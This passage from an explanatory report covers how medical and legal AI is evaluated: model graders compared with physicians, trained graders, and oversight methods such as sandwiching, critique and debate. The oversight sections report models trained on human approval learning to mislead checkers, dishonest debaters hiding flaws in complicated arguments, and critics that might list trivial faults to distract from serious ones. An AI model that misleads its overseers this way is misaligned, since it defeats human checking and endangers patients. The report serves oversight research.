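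A rubric can also become less useful as models change. On the shared criteria alone, GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-5's reasoning version scored 95.7%, so these criteria now do little to distinguish between good models. A model in training may also develop faults that the rubric's writers never saw. *MetaRubric* (2026) therefore revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require.

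OpenAI relies on physicians to find new problems and turns their feedback into new criteria. Physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, but ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, so the reviews equal less than 0.1% of one week's messages. A rare new kind of error could affect many patients before a physician sees it and someone adds it to a rubric.

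## Model graders tested against doctors and lawyers

OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 applied HealthBench's shared criteria about as well as physicians did. Researchers have since compared model graders with experts on many other tasks, with mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* lists 13 medical studies in which graders matched experts' judgments between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Some of this spread comes from how researchers define a match. In one study, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

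### Off-the-shelf graders on five medical tasks

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, compared graders on several tasks. They assembled the GRAND-ROUNDS dataset from seven earlier studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers written by 160 clinicians and nine AI models.

Two of the five tasks used to test the graders ask for a list of possible diagnoses, either for difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) or for real emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Physicians score each list from 0 to 5 by how close it comes to the correct diagnosis. The other three tasks have longer rubrics. One gives up to 19 points for diagnostic reasoning, such as the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the others score decisions about a patient's care and the quality of consultation notes.

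Each grader received the same rubric as the physicians. Buckley and colleagues counted a grader as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on the 0–5 scale, or within 10% of the maximum on the other rubrics. PrecepTron, in the last column, is a grader they trained from Qwen3-32B, an open model.

| Task | Two physicians | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron |
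|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM diagnoses | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 82% | 92% |
| Emergency diagnoses | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 46% | 61% |
| Care decisions | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 72% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 76% | 81% |

None of the off-the-shelf models matched the physicians on all five tasks. The models differed most on diagnostic reasoning, where Claude and GPT-5 gave average marks of 57% and 59%, while Gemini and the physicians both gave 74%. On emergency diagnoses, however, Claude was the most lenient of the three models and more lenient than the physicians. A hospital therefore can't correct a grader by adding the same number of points on every task, and a good result on one task is little reason to trust the same model on another.

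The comparison with physicians is also easier to pass than it looks. The first column compares one physician with another, but the researchers compared the graders with a settled or average score wherever several physicians had marked an answer. Such a score is easier to match because individual physicians' quirks partly cancel out.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*. They built MedQADE, a set of 3,800 German exam-style questions with answers from five AI models, and had ten physicians all mark the answers to the same 200 questions. Pairs of physicians agreed at an average kappa of 0.61, while a single physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine at 0.71. Of nine model graders, two scored above 0.61 and none reached 0.71. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.69.

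### Training a grader on a few cases

Buckley and colleagues trained PrecepTron on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task and tested it on other cases. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. PrecepTron runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company.

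Each training case had many answers. The two diagnostic reasoning cases had 93 scored answers between them, and training on these raised agreement from 46% to 61%.

Most answers in these studies were good, so physicians mostly gave high scores. A grader trained on such scores can learn to give nearly everything a high mark, like the grader in the opening example that labelled every answer safe. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues sorted the training answers into low, middle and high scores and repeated answers from the smaller groups up to five times, until the groups were closer in size. This balanced resampling raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.72 on consultation notes, although simple agreement rose only from 77% to 79%. It barely changed kappa on the other four tasks, so it seems to be an easy precaution rather than the main reason the training worked.

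PrecepTron agreed with physicians at least as well as they agreed with each other on NEJM diagnoses, emergency diagnoses and consultation notes. It fell six points short of that level on diagnostic reasoning and 15 points short on care decisions, where Claude did better without training. On emergency diagnoses, training brought more of its scores within a point of the physicians', but kappa dropped from 0.68 to 0.60, so the trained grader was probably worse at telling good answers from poor ones.

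Putting physicians' scores in the prompt worked worse than training on them. Adding five scored examples to the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement with physicians on consultation notes from 76% to 67%. Using a program that searches for better prompts lowered its agreement on care decisions from 72% to 63%.

For a new task, Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 answers, including poor ones, each scored by at least two physicians. If two physicians each spent ten minutes per answer on 100 answers, the scoring would take about 33 hours in total and cost roughly $3,700 at Mercor's reported average rate. That is far less than the cost of writing a large set of rubrics, though the developer would need more scored answers to test the grader.

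### Reproducing five studies

Buckley and colleagues then used PrecepTron to re-mark the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases used to train it. The new marks supported the same main findings, including that GPT-4 did at least as well as physicians with only conventional resources, both in diagnosing patients and in deciding on their care.

This is good evidence that PrecepTron learned how the original physicians marked, but not that they marked correctly. A grader trained on a lenient panel will be lenient too, so studies that use it will reproduce any conclusion that depends on that leniency. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest making use of it by training one grader on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then checking whether a study's conclusion stays the same.

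### High marks from the first 50 tokens

A model grader makes it possible to run experiments that would take physicians far too long to mark. Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the beginning of each case, then gradually more of it, and had PrecepTron mark the answer at each stage. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens come to about 40 words. A typical NEJM case has about 1,600.

Given 50 tokens or fewer of the case text, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the NEJM cases, and in its first three guesses for 14%. In one case, it saw only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this" and correctly suggested a rare inflammation of the brain linked to ovarian tumours. GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the journal published these cases after the model's training data ended. Presumably it has learned which illnesses the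 journal tends to choose for patients of a given age and sex.

The longer rubrics were even easier to satisfy. On all four diagnostic reasoning cases kept for testing, GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the marks within 50 tokens. In three of those cases, the three diagnoses it listed did not include the correct one. One patient with fever and a painful eye had a heart infection, which GPT-5 didn't mention. Most of the rubric's points are for sensible reasoning about the diagnoses proposed, so a well-argued wrong answer can score highly.

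GPT-5 also reached 80% within 50 tokens on four of five questions about patient care, and within 10 tokens on three of them. Some of these questions hardly depended on the patient. One was how to investigate unintended weight loss, and a good textbook could provide the answer.

PrecepTron's leniency explains part of this result. It gave full marks to a list of common causes of a racing heart when the patient had a hole between the gullet and the sac around the heart. Buckley and colleagues think it may have learned this leniency from a generous physician. The experiment also included very few reasoning and care cases, but it still suggests that these rubrics reward plausible general answers and do little to test whether a model uses the details of a case. A perfectly accurate grader would have the same problem because it would apply the same rubrics.

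Developers could use this experiment to check a rubric before relying on it. If an answer based on the opening sentence scores nearly as well as one based on the whole case, the rubric needs more points for findings that appear later. Buckley and colleagues also recommend releasing information in stages and giving credit when a model revises its answer appropriately.

### Narrow questions and open ones

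Model graders do best when the question is narrow and the answer is visible in the text. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated emergency consultations in which a patient kept pressing an AI doctor for an unnecessary scan, antibiotic or opioid. Three AI models voted on whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians independently judged 95 of the conversations and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.94. The models' majority verdict agreed with the two physicians at kappas of 0.96 and 0.94.

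*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a similar result for answers to patients' questions about surgery. The grader sorted the answers into four defined categories and matched physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

Agreement can also vary a lot within one study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested graders on chatbot replies to people showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the person for help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the person's beliefs. Deciding what counts as embellishing a delusion takes more judgment than checking whether a reply contains a referral.

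Broad quality scores are even harder for model graders to match. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) had six clinicians and five AI models score answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda, from 1 to 5 on each of 11 criteria. To pass on a criterion, a model's expected score had to be within 0.2 points of the clinicians', with 95% probability. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, passed on four criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient on eight, and GPT-5 was too harsh on eight.

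Williams and colleagues contrast this with HealthBench. Much of the difference probably comes from HealthBench's specific yes-or-no criteria. The physician who wrote each criterion has already decided what matters, so the grader only has to check for it. A grader asked whether a reply leaves out anything important also has to work out what is important.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model graders could pick out incomplete answers. In one of their datasets, clinicians had listed the omissions in 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, and rated how harmful each could be. The best grader's AUC for picking out incomplete answers was 0.56, barely better than guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers, so the grader would have saved them almost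 no work.

Even when a grader and a clinician both marked an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only 24.6% of the time. In one example about exercise in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the grader flagged missing warnings about conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as pre-eclampsia. A developer who compared only the verdicts would record this as agreement and, if they followed the grader, would fix the wrong omission.

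DeLucia and colleagues didn't use the strongest models available, and two clinicians might list different omissions. On their second dataset, which came from HealthBench, the best AUC was 0.66. That result is weaker evidence because the labels for which answers were complete came from GPT-4.1 rather than a clinician.

Breaking an open question into smaller ones makes it easier to mark consistently. *ClinConsensus* gives each case 30 yes-or-no criteria, and two groups of physicians applying them agreed at an average macro F1 of 0.77. GPT-5.1 scored 0.76 against the physicians. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.78 without special training and 0.83 after training on physicians' decisions. The trained model agreed with each group better than the groups agreed with each other, possibly because training averaged out individual physicians' inconsistencies. It was tested on answers from AI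 models not used in its training, but the answers were apparently to the same 250 cases, so it might do worse on new cases and criteria.

The pattern has exceptions. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of AI models scored diagnoses of hospital patients, a broad task. The models agreed with the original expert panels better than a second group of experts did, although the second group re-scored only 30 cases. *Artificial Authority*, a review of model graders in healthcare, supports the general pattern. It found that model graders can come close to clinicians when a task concerns observable properties and has an explicit rubric.

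A grader may be reliable on one criterion and poor on the next, so one overall agreement figure isn't enough. In *AI Consilium*, a test of AI second opinions, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should validate a grader separately on each criterion. They gave their grader separate instructions for each criterion and tuned them against physicians' scores.

### Mistakes that graders share

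Many developers take a vote or an average across several graders, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. This sometimes helps. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* places such panels near the top of its range, including one of three models that reached 90% agreement on lung cancer care. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the graders make, just as it couldn't when most ophthalmologists missed the same tiny lesions.

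In Williams and colleagues' study, the AI models agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.32 among the clinicians and 0.22 between models and clinicians. The models' agreement with one another could therefore be mistaken for greater reliability. Nearly all the models gave every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the Rwandan clinicians found bias in some answers. Even the best weighted combination of models matched the clinicians on only five of the 11 criteria, one more than Claude alone.

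Voting can also remove a correct minority view. In the simulated emergency consultations, the two physicians marked 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as avoidance, meaning that the AI doctor neither granted nor properly refused the request. The panel of models marked none. One of its three models marked 7.4%, but the other two outvoted it every time. The panel also classed more conversations as appropriate refusals than either physician did, so it was probably counting some avoidance as appropriate refusal.

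Model graders can also share a tendency to be too lenient. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tested whether graders could tell if a model had responded appropriately to an incomplete description of a patient. All four graders were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, and combining their verdicts didn't improve agreement with the clinicians. The comparison covered only 50 answers, but a developer relying on those graders would have thought its model safer than the stricter clinician did.

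Graders may also favour answers from their own model. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five graders scored their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher than unrelated models did. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic favouritism, so the bias seems to depend on the models and the task. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a grader from a different company. Clinicians in the Rwandan study favoured answers written by people, and did so more strongly than any of the models favoured answers from its own family.

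Physicians also abstained more often than most of the model graders in MedQADE, where they could decline to mark an answer if they lacked the expertise. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained at most 0.5% of the time overall, and the two most accurate never did. Because these graders rarely flagged difficult answers, a developer who wanted them to mark the easy ones and pass the difficult ones to a physician would need another way to choose, such as sending a physician every answer to a question that other physicians had rated hard.

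### How much the choice of grader matters

A hospital can't tell from an agreement figure whether it would have made a different decision with experts. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) examined this for German medical documents, testing six open models that a hospital can run on its own computers. Replacing the experts with a model grader changed 57.2% of the ratings and reversed 41.7% of the choices between two discharge summaries. The grader also missed 10.2% of the clinical errors in letters to patients.

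The graders changed their preference in 17% to 34% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, so some of the reversed choices had nothing to do with medicine. In the letters, the graders caught between 13% and 90% of the errors. The one that caught 90% had the lowest overall agreement with the experts, presumably because it also raised more false alarms. A hospital that chose its grader by overall agreement would therefore have rejected the one that found the most harmful content.

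Changing the grader seems to affect the top of a ranking of AI models less than the rest. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave model graders the same pairs of answers that specialists had compared. The graders generally picked the same best model as the specialists but ordered the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so much that its ranking had a slight negative correlation with the specialists'. In *ClinConsensus*, switching from GPT-5.1 to the physician-trained grader changed one of the top three models.

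Developers will use model graders anyway because they are so much cheaper. In the Rwandan study, a clinician's evaluation cost $9.17 per answer, compared with about $0.12 for the most expensive grader. For 3,000 answers, that is about $27,500 against $360. A sensible compromise is to have a grader check every answer against narrow questions and pay experts to judge the open questions on a sample. The experts would also spot-check the grader's work on the narrow questions whenever the model changes.

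### Graders and lawyers

Scale AI's *PRBench* (2025) uses the same method as HealthBench to test models in law and finance. For this benchmark, 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and the criteria for marking them, and a model marks the answers against those criteria.

Document review gives some idea of how closely a model can follow a lawyer's judgment, although there the model judges emails and attachments instead of AI answers. The Redgrave lawyers reported recall and precision for the two tests described earlier, and agreement and kappa can be calculated from those figures.

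| Test | Reviewer | Agreement with expert lawyers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory investigation | Generative AI tool | 89% | 0.76 |
| Opioid lawsuits | Generative AI tool | 83% | 0.36 |
| Opioid lawsuits | 24 reviewers with older software | 90% | 0.44 |

The kappa of 0.76 is about as good as the better medical results. Kappa was much lower in the opioid test, partly because the question was harder and partly because only 7% of the sample was responsive, compared with 35% in the other test. Despite its lower kappa, the tool had higher recall than the human team.

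The medical studies suggest that a model grader can probably handle narrow legal criteria, such as whether a memo states the correct filing deadline, once a lawyer has put the deadline in the rubric. Whether the memo recommends a sensible settlement is probably harder to grade, because it depends on the client's finances, the judge and how much risk the client will accept, and the lawyer may know things about these that aren't in the prompt. Lawyers can also reasonably disagree about such advice, so a developer should measure how often they do before counting a grader's disagreement with one lawyer as an error.

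## Model help for people checking AI: sandwiching, critique and debate

The tests of model graders all used experts' judgments as the standard, which makes sense only while the experts are better than the system they judge. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's clinical chatbot already outscored specialists who had unlimited time, so when a doctor disagrees with a system like that, either may be wrong.

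### A system that out-diagnoses physicians

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). Most medical AI models receive all of a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead selects questions for the patient, chooses tests based on the answers, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

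MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the physicians worked individually and that the simulation does not show how patients would fare.

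*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. A gatekeeper language model holds the full case and reveals a finding only when the physician or AI system asks for it. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic.

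A model grader then compares the final diagnosis with the published one. It counts a diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment. When physicians graded 112 of the diagnoses, they disagreed with the grader on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those.

In that earlier version, 21 generalists averaged 20% without references. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that doctors normally have textbooks and colleagues to consult, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. The Science study partly answers the first objection, since its physicians had references, which helped but left them at less than half of MAI-DxO's score. It still included no specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard. Every patient in the journal's cases was ill, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose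 a disease in a healthy person.

The gap will probably widen. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's MAI-DxO did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) describes a similar result from a comparison of emergency room diagnoses that used o1-preview, a much older OpenAI model.

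### Checking an answer the checker would have missed

Microsoft could score its system because the published cases came with a final diagnosis. A hospital has no such answer when the patient arrives.

Suppose a physician reviews MAI-DxO's diagnoses in cases like these and substitutes their own whenever the two differ. Accuracy would then be the physician's 36%. If the physician accepted every diagnosis, it would be the system's 83%. To improve on that, the physician has to catch some of the wrong diagnoses without overturning too many of the right ones.

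This may be possible because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In one case from Nori and colleagues, a patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser in the hospital. An ordinary AI model suggested antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. In response to a question from MAI-DxO, the patient admitted drinking sanitiser. A blood test confirmed this, and even a physician who would never have thought of sanitiser could read the result.

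A lawyer can look up whether a case cited in a brief exists, but advice on whether a client should settle is harder to check. Researchers have therefore tried to build tools that help people judge work they could not have done themselves.

### Sandwiching

To test whether such help works, researchers need a way to tell when the person being helped has judged correctly. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed one in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), which began with the example of health advice. The language model GPT-3 seemed to contain more knowledge about illness than the people one might ask on Reddit, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra wanted to know how people can get the best advice from a model with more knowledge than they have, and how they can tell that they have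 got it.

Her method, sandwiching, uses a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. Applied to medical advice, it would go roughly as follows:

1. Researchers choose a model that knows more medicine than lay people but less than specialists.
2. Lay people train or correct the model, using whatever help the researchers have devised.
3. Specialists, who have taken no part so far, judge the results.
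4. If the lay people's judgments come close to the specialists', the help has worked.

Cotra's examples were people who can't program supervising a coding model, people who know little economics or physics supervising a model that answers questions about those subjects, and people who speak only one language supervising a translation model. Models could help these supervisors by explaining technical terms or summarising relevant papers. Researchers could also divide a hard problem among many people, have the model explain its reasoning in simpler terms, or train the supervisors better.

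The experts have to stay out of the supervision. In the comments on her post, Cotra agreed with a commenter that no data from the experts should be used in training. If the lay people's tools were trained on specialists' labels, the method might work only where specialists already exist, which would make it useless for a system that surpasses them all.

Sandwiching therefore needs experts to validate a method of supervision, but not to run it. If two specialists each spent ten minutes per case on 500 test cases, the work would take about 167 hours and cost about $18,000 at Mercor's reported average rate. The system in the opening example needed 5,000 hours of checking every day. The specialists would have to repeat the validation when the model changed, but even repeating it monthly would cost far less than daily review.

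Bowman and colleagues ran an early sandwiching experiment in 2022. They used exam questions from many fields and questions about long stories that participants didn't have time to read, with the datasets' answer keys standing in for experts. Participants discussed each question with a chatbot they knew to be unreliable, and they answered more accurately than the chatbot did alone or than they did without it. This was an encouraging start, because Bowman and colleagues regarded plain conversation as the most basic form of help. But the questions were multiple-choice, each with one agreed answer, and a patient's case may not have one.

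Limiting people's time, as Bowman and colleagues did with the stories, is also a convenient way to create a less capable group. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested it, along with withholding relevant facts. Time limits suit medicine well because hospitals already have too little expert time. Researchers could give one group of physicians three minutes and a model's help, then compare their verdicts with those of physicians who had an hour.

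One commenter on Cotra's post expected supervisors in sandwiching to reward answers that look good to them without being good. The held-back experts would catch such answers if they weren't fooled too. The same commenter compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but after centuries of practice they still usually produce a worse contract than an owner who is also a legal expert would. This is a good reason to expect modest results on the advice that the CUAD paper calls counselling, where the client holds much of the relevant knowledge.

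The HealthBench physicians disagreed on more than a fifth of their shared judgments, although another commenter thought medical advice was an easy case because people largely agree on how to judge it. Lay supervisors who matched one physician 80% of the time might therefore be doing as well as a second physician would, and researchers need at least two experts per case to find out.

Cotra also considered what happens once a model is better than everyone. She argued that if the same kind of help works at several levels of human ability and in several fields, there is no particular reason for it to stop working just above the level of the best experts. She said she was very unsure about this stage. Her argument is reasonable for a model slightly better than the experts but much weaker for one far ahead of them, which may make kinds of mistakes that nobody in the earlier experiments had to catch.

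### Critique

One kind of help is a critique, in which a model points out possible flaws in an answer. For a draft discharge summary, the process could work like this:

1. One model writes the summary from the patient's record.
2. A second model, or another copy of the first, reads both and lists specific problems, such as a blood thinner missing from the medication list.
3. The reviewer looks up each point in the record and decides whether it is right.
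4. If developers are training the critic, they reward it for problems that the reviewer confirms.

When a model points out a possible error, the reviewer can check it without searching the whole record. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. The critiques also helped with summaries that humans had written to be misleading.

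In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic model to find bugs in code. They had contractors insert bugs, so they knew what the critic should find. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, but it also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone. They helped mainly by throwing out its false criticisms, so they reported fewer imaginary bugs.

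Like model graders, critics can raise mostly false alarms when serious errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 discharge summaries contain a serious error, a critic that finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the sound summaries will raise 16 true alarms and 98 false ones. A doctor would read 114 summaries instead of 1,000, but might soon start dismissing the alarms without checking them.

How the critic presents its findings also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, people who saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence relied on it too much, while those who saw only the search results and evidence it had found trusted it more appropriately. A medical critic might therefore do better to highlight the line in the record that lists the blood thinner and let the doctor notice that the summary omits it. The Redgrave lawyers instead showed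 their expert the tool's reasoning.

MAI-DxO has a built-in critic. A single language model plays five doctors, one of whom, "Dr. Challenger", looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it. The others rank the hypotheses, choose tests, control costs and check the panel's consistency. Nori and colleagues report that this arrangement raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies. When they read cases where the panel and the ordinary model disagreed, they found that the panel had often looked for contrary evidence while the ordinary model kept its initial hypothesis.

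The gain was much smaller for the best model. OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% alone and 81.9% with the panel, a difference that was not statistically significant, although the panel spent about 40% less on tests. Self-criticism may add less as models improve. Because one model plays every role, Dr. Challenger is likely to share the blind spots of the doctor it is challenging, much as panels of model graders shared one another's mistakes. The experiment measured how much the panel improved an AI system's diagnoses. It did not test whether a physician who read the panel's arguments could tell when the final diagnosis was wrong.

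### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). For a patient with chest pain, it might go like this:

1. One model argues that the patient has a blood clot in the lung, and the other that it is pneumonia.
2. Each presents evidence from the record, quoting the passages it relies on.
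3. Each attacks the other's case, and they may go through several rounds.
4. A doctor who has not read the full record decides which is right.
5. In training, the winning model receives the reward.

The method assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. If the first model overlooks a scan that rules out a clot, the second has an incentive to cite it, and the doctor needs to check only that scan. Even if the models argue over thousands of pages, the doctor could read just a few lines.

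Early experiments mostly used questions about long stories that the judges could not read. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for each of two answers, but the arguments didn't help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues let human debaters argue over several rounds. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

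Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which suggests that persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more.

In all these experiments, the judge lacked the text but could understand it. Debate may help less when the judge has all the information but can't evaluate it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models to judge stronger ones. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every type of task. Compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped them only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. The results were mixed on mathematics, coding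 and other tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate may therefore be more useful to a busy cardiologist faced with a patient's long cardiac record than to a family doctor deciding between two rare heart conditions.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, comes closer to medicine. People judged claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers on opposite sides or one adviser. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points overall. People with mainstream views about the disease gained 15.2 points, but sceptics gained only 4.7. Judges' existing beliefs thus limited how much debate helped them, which could also be a problem with doctors who have strong opinions about a treatment.

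A dishonest debater may also make a wrong argument too complicated to refute, with so many plausible steps that the opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate in which one model breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The result is theoretical and doesn't yet show that a physician could judge a real case this way.

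Training a model on human approval can make its errors harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way and then asked people with limited time to check their answers. The models became better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. On reading questions, people accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often than before the training. A critic or debater rewarded for persuading its judge could also learn to mislead, so developers need to reward it for being right. That requires a person or another source to supply the correct answer.

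### Alerts for clinicians in Nairobi

The best evidence from real patients comes from a tool that checks people instead of AI. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed largely by clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda and OpenAI built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record for possible mistakes during a visit. Green means the model found no problems, yellow means there is something to consider, and red means there is a potentially serious error. Clinicians must review a red alert before going on, but they still make every decision.

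Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision support tool, over 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Then 108 independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

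Those figures imply that the physicians still found a diagnostic error in more than a quarter of the visits with AI Consult, though some of these errors may be debatable.

The tool's success also depended on how Penda introduced it. Clinicians often left red alerts unresolved early on, and the clinics used coaching and feedback to change that. Over time, clinicians with AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts, so they were apparently learning from it. A hospital that introduced a similar tool without coaching and feedback might see much less benefit.

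OpenAI helped to run the study and supplied the model. The physicians judged written records, so some of the improvement could come from clinicians documenting their work more fully after a prompt. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover, so a study would need to be very large, or concentrate on sicker patients, to detect an effect. Penda and the health organisation PATH planned a randomised trial to study patients' outcomes.

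Penda's clinicians could judge most alerts because the alerts concerned ordinary primary care. They had also met the patient and knew why they had chosen a drug. A physician reviewing MAI-DxO's diagnosis of a rare disease lacks these advantages, so the study only indirectly supports using model critics to supervise an AI system that knows more than its reviewer.

### Evidence needed before experts step back

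A hospital might want nurses using a model critic to take over checks of AI output that physicians now do. It should first compare the nurses with physicians who get only the few minutes per case they would have in practice, since that is the review the nurses would replace. It should also test whether the nurses and the critic do better together than either does alone. If the critic does just as well without the nurses, they add cost and make the output look supervised without improving the checks.

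The comparison needs many dangerous outputs. Even if the nurses caught 300 out of 300, their true miss rate could be as high as about 1%. If one output in 100 is dangerous, physicians would have to read around 30,000 ordinary outputs to find 300 dangerous ones, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes each. Planting errors, as McAleese and colleagues did with code, is much quicker. But a planted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself and explained confidently, so the test should include both.

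Developers should also test the method against a model that is trying to win approval for wrong answers. A reviewer who does well with a helpful critic may do badly with one that has learned to distract from serious faults by listing trivial ones. As with model graders, it is sensible to choose a critic from a different company.

If a system is better than every available expert, its answers have to be checked against something other than expert opinion, such as a biopsy, a later test or what happened to the patient. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. When the two disagree, the comparison alone won't show which is right, so the researchers would need to follow those patients until the diagnosis became clear. This will be much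 harder in law, because a client who settles never learns what the court would have decided.

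## Doctors reviewing an AI's consultations: Google's AMIE experiment

Google has tested a system in which an AI interviews patients but a physician decides what advice they receive. Its research chatbot, the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), takes the patient's history and drafts a diagnosis and plan, which the physician reviews later. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a simulated trial of it.

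### How the arrangement works

Vedadi and colleagues call this version guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE. It must not give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. A consultation goes as follows:

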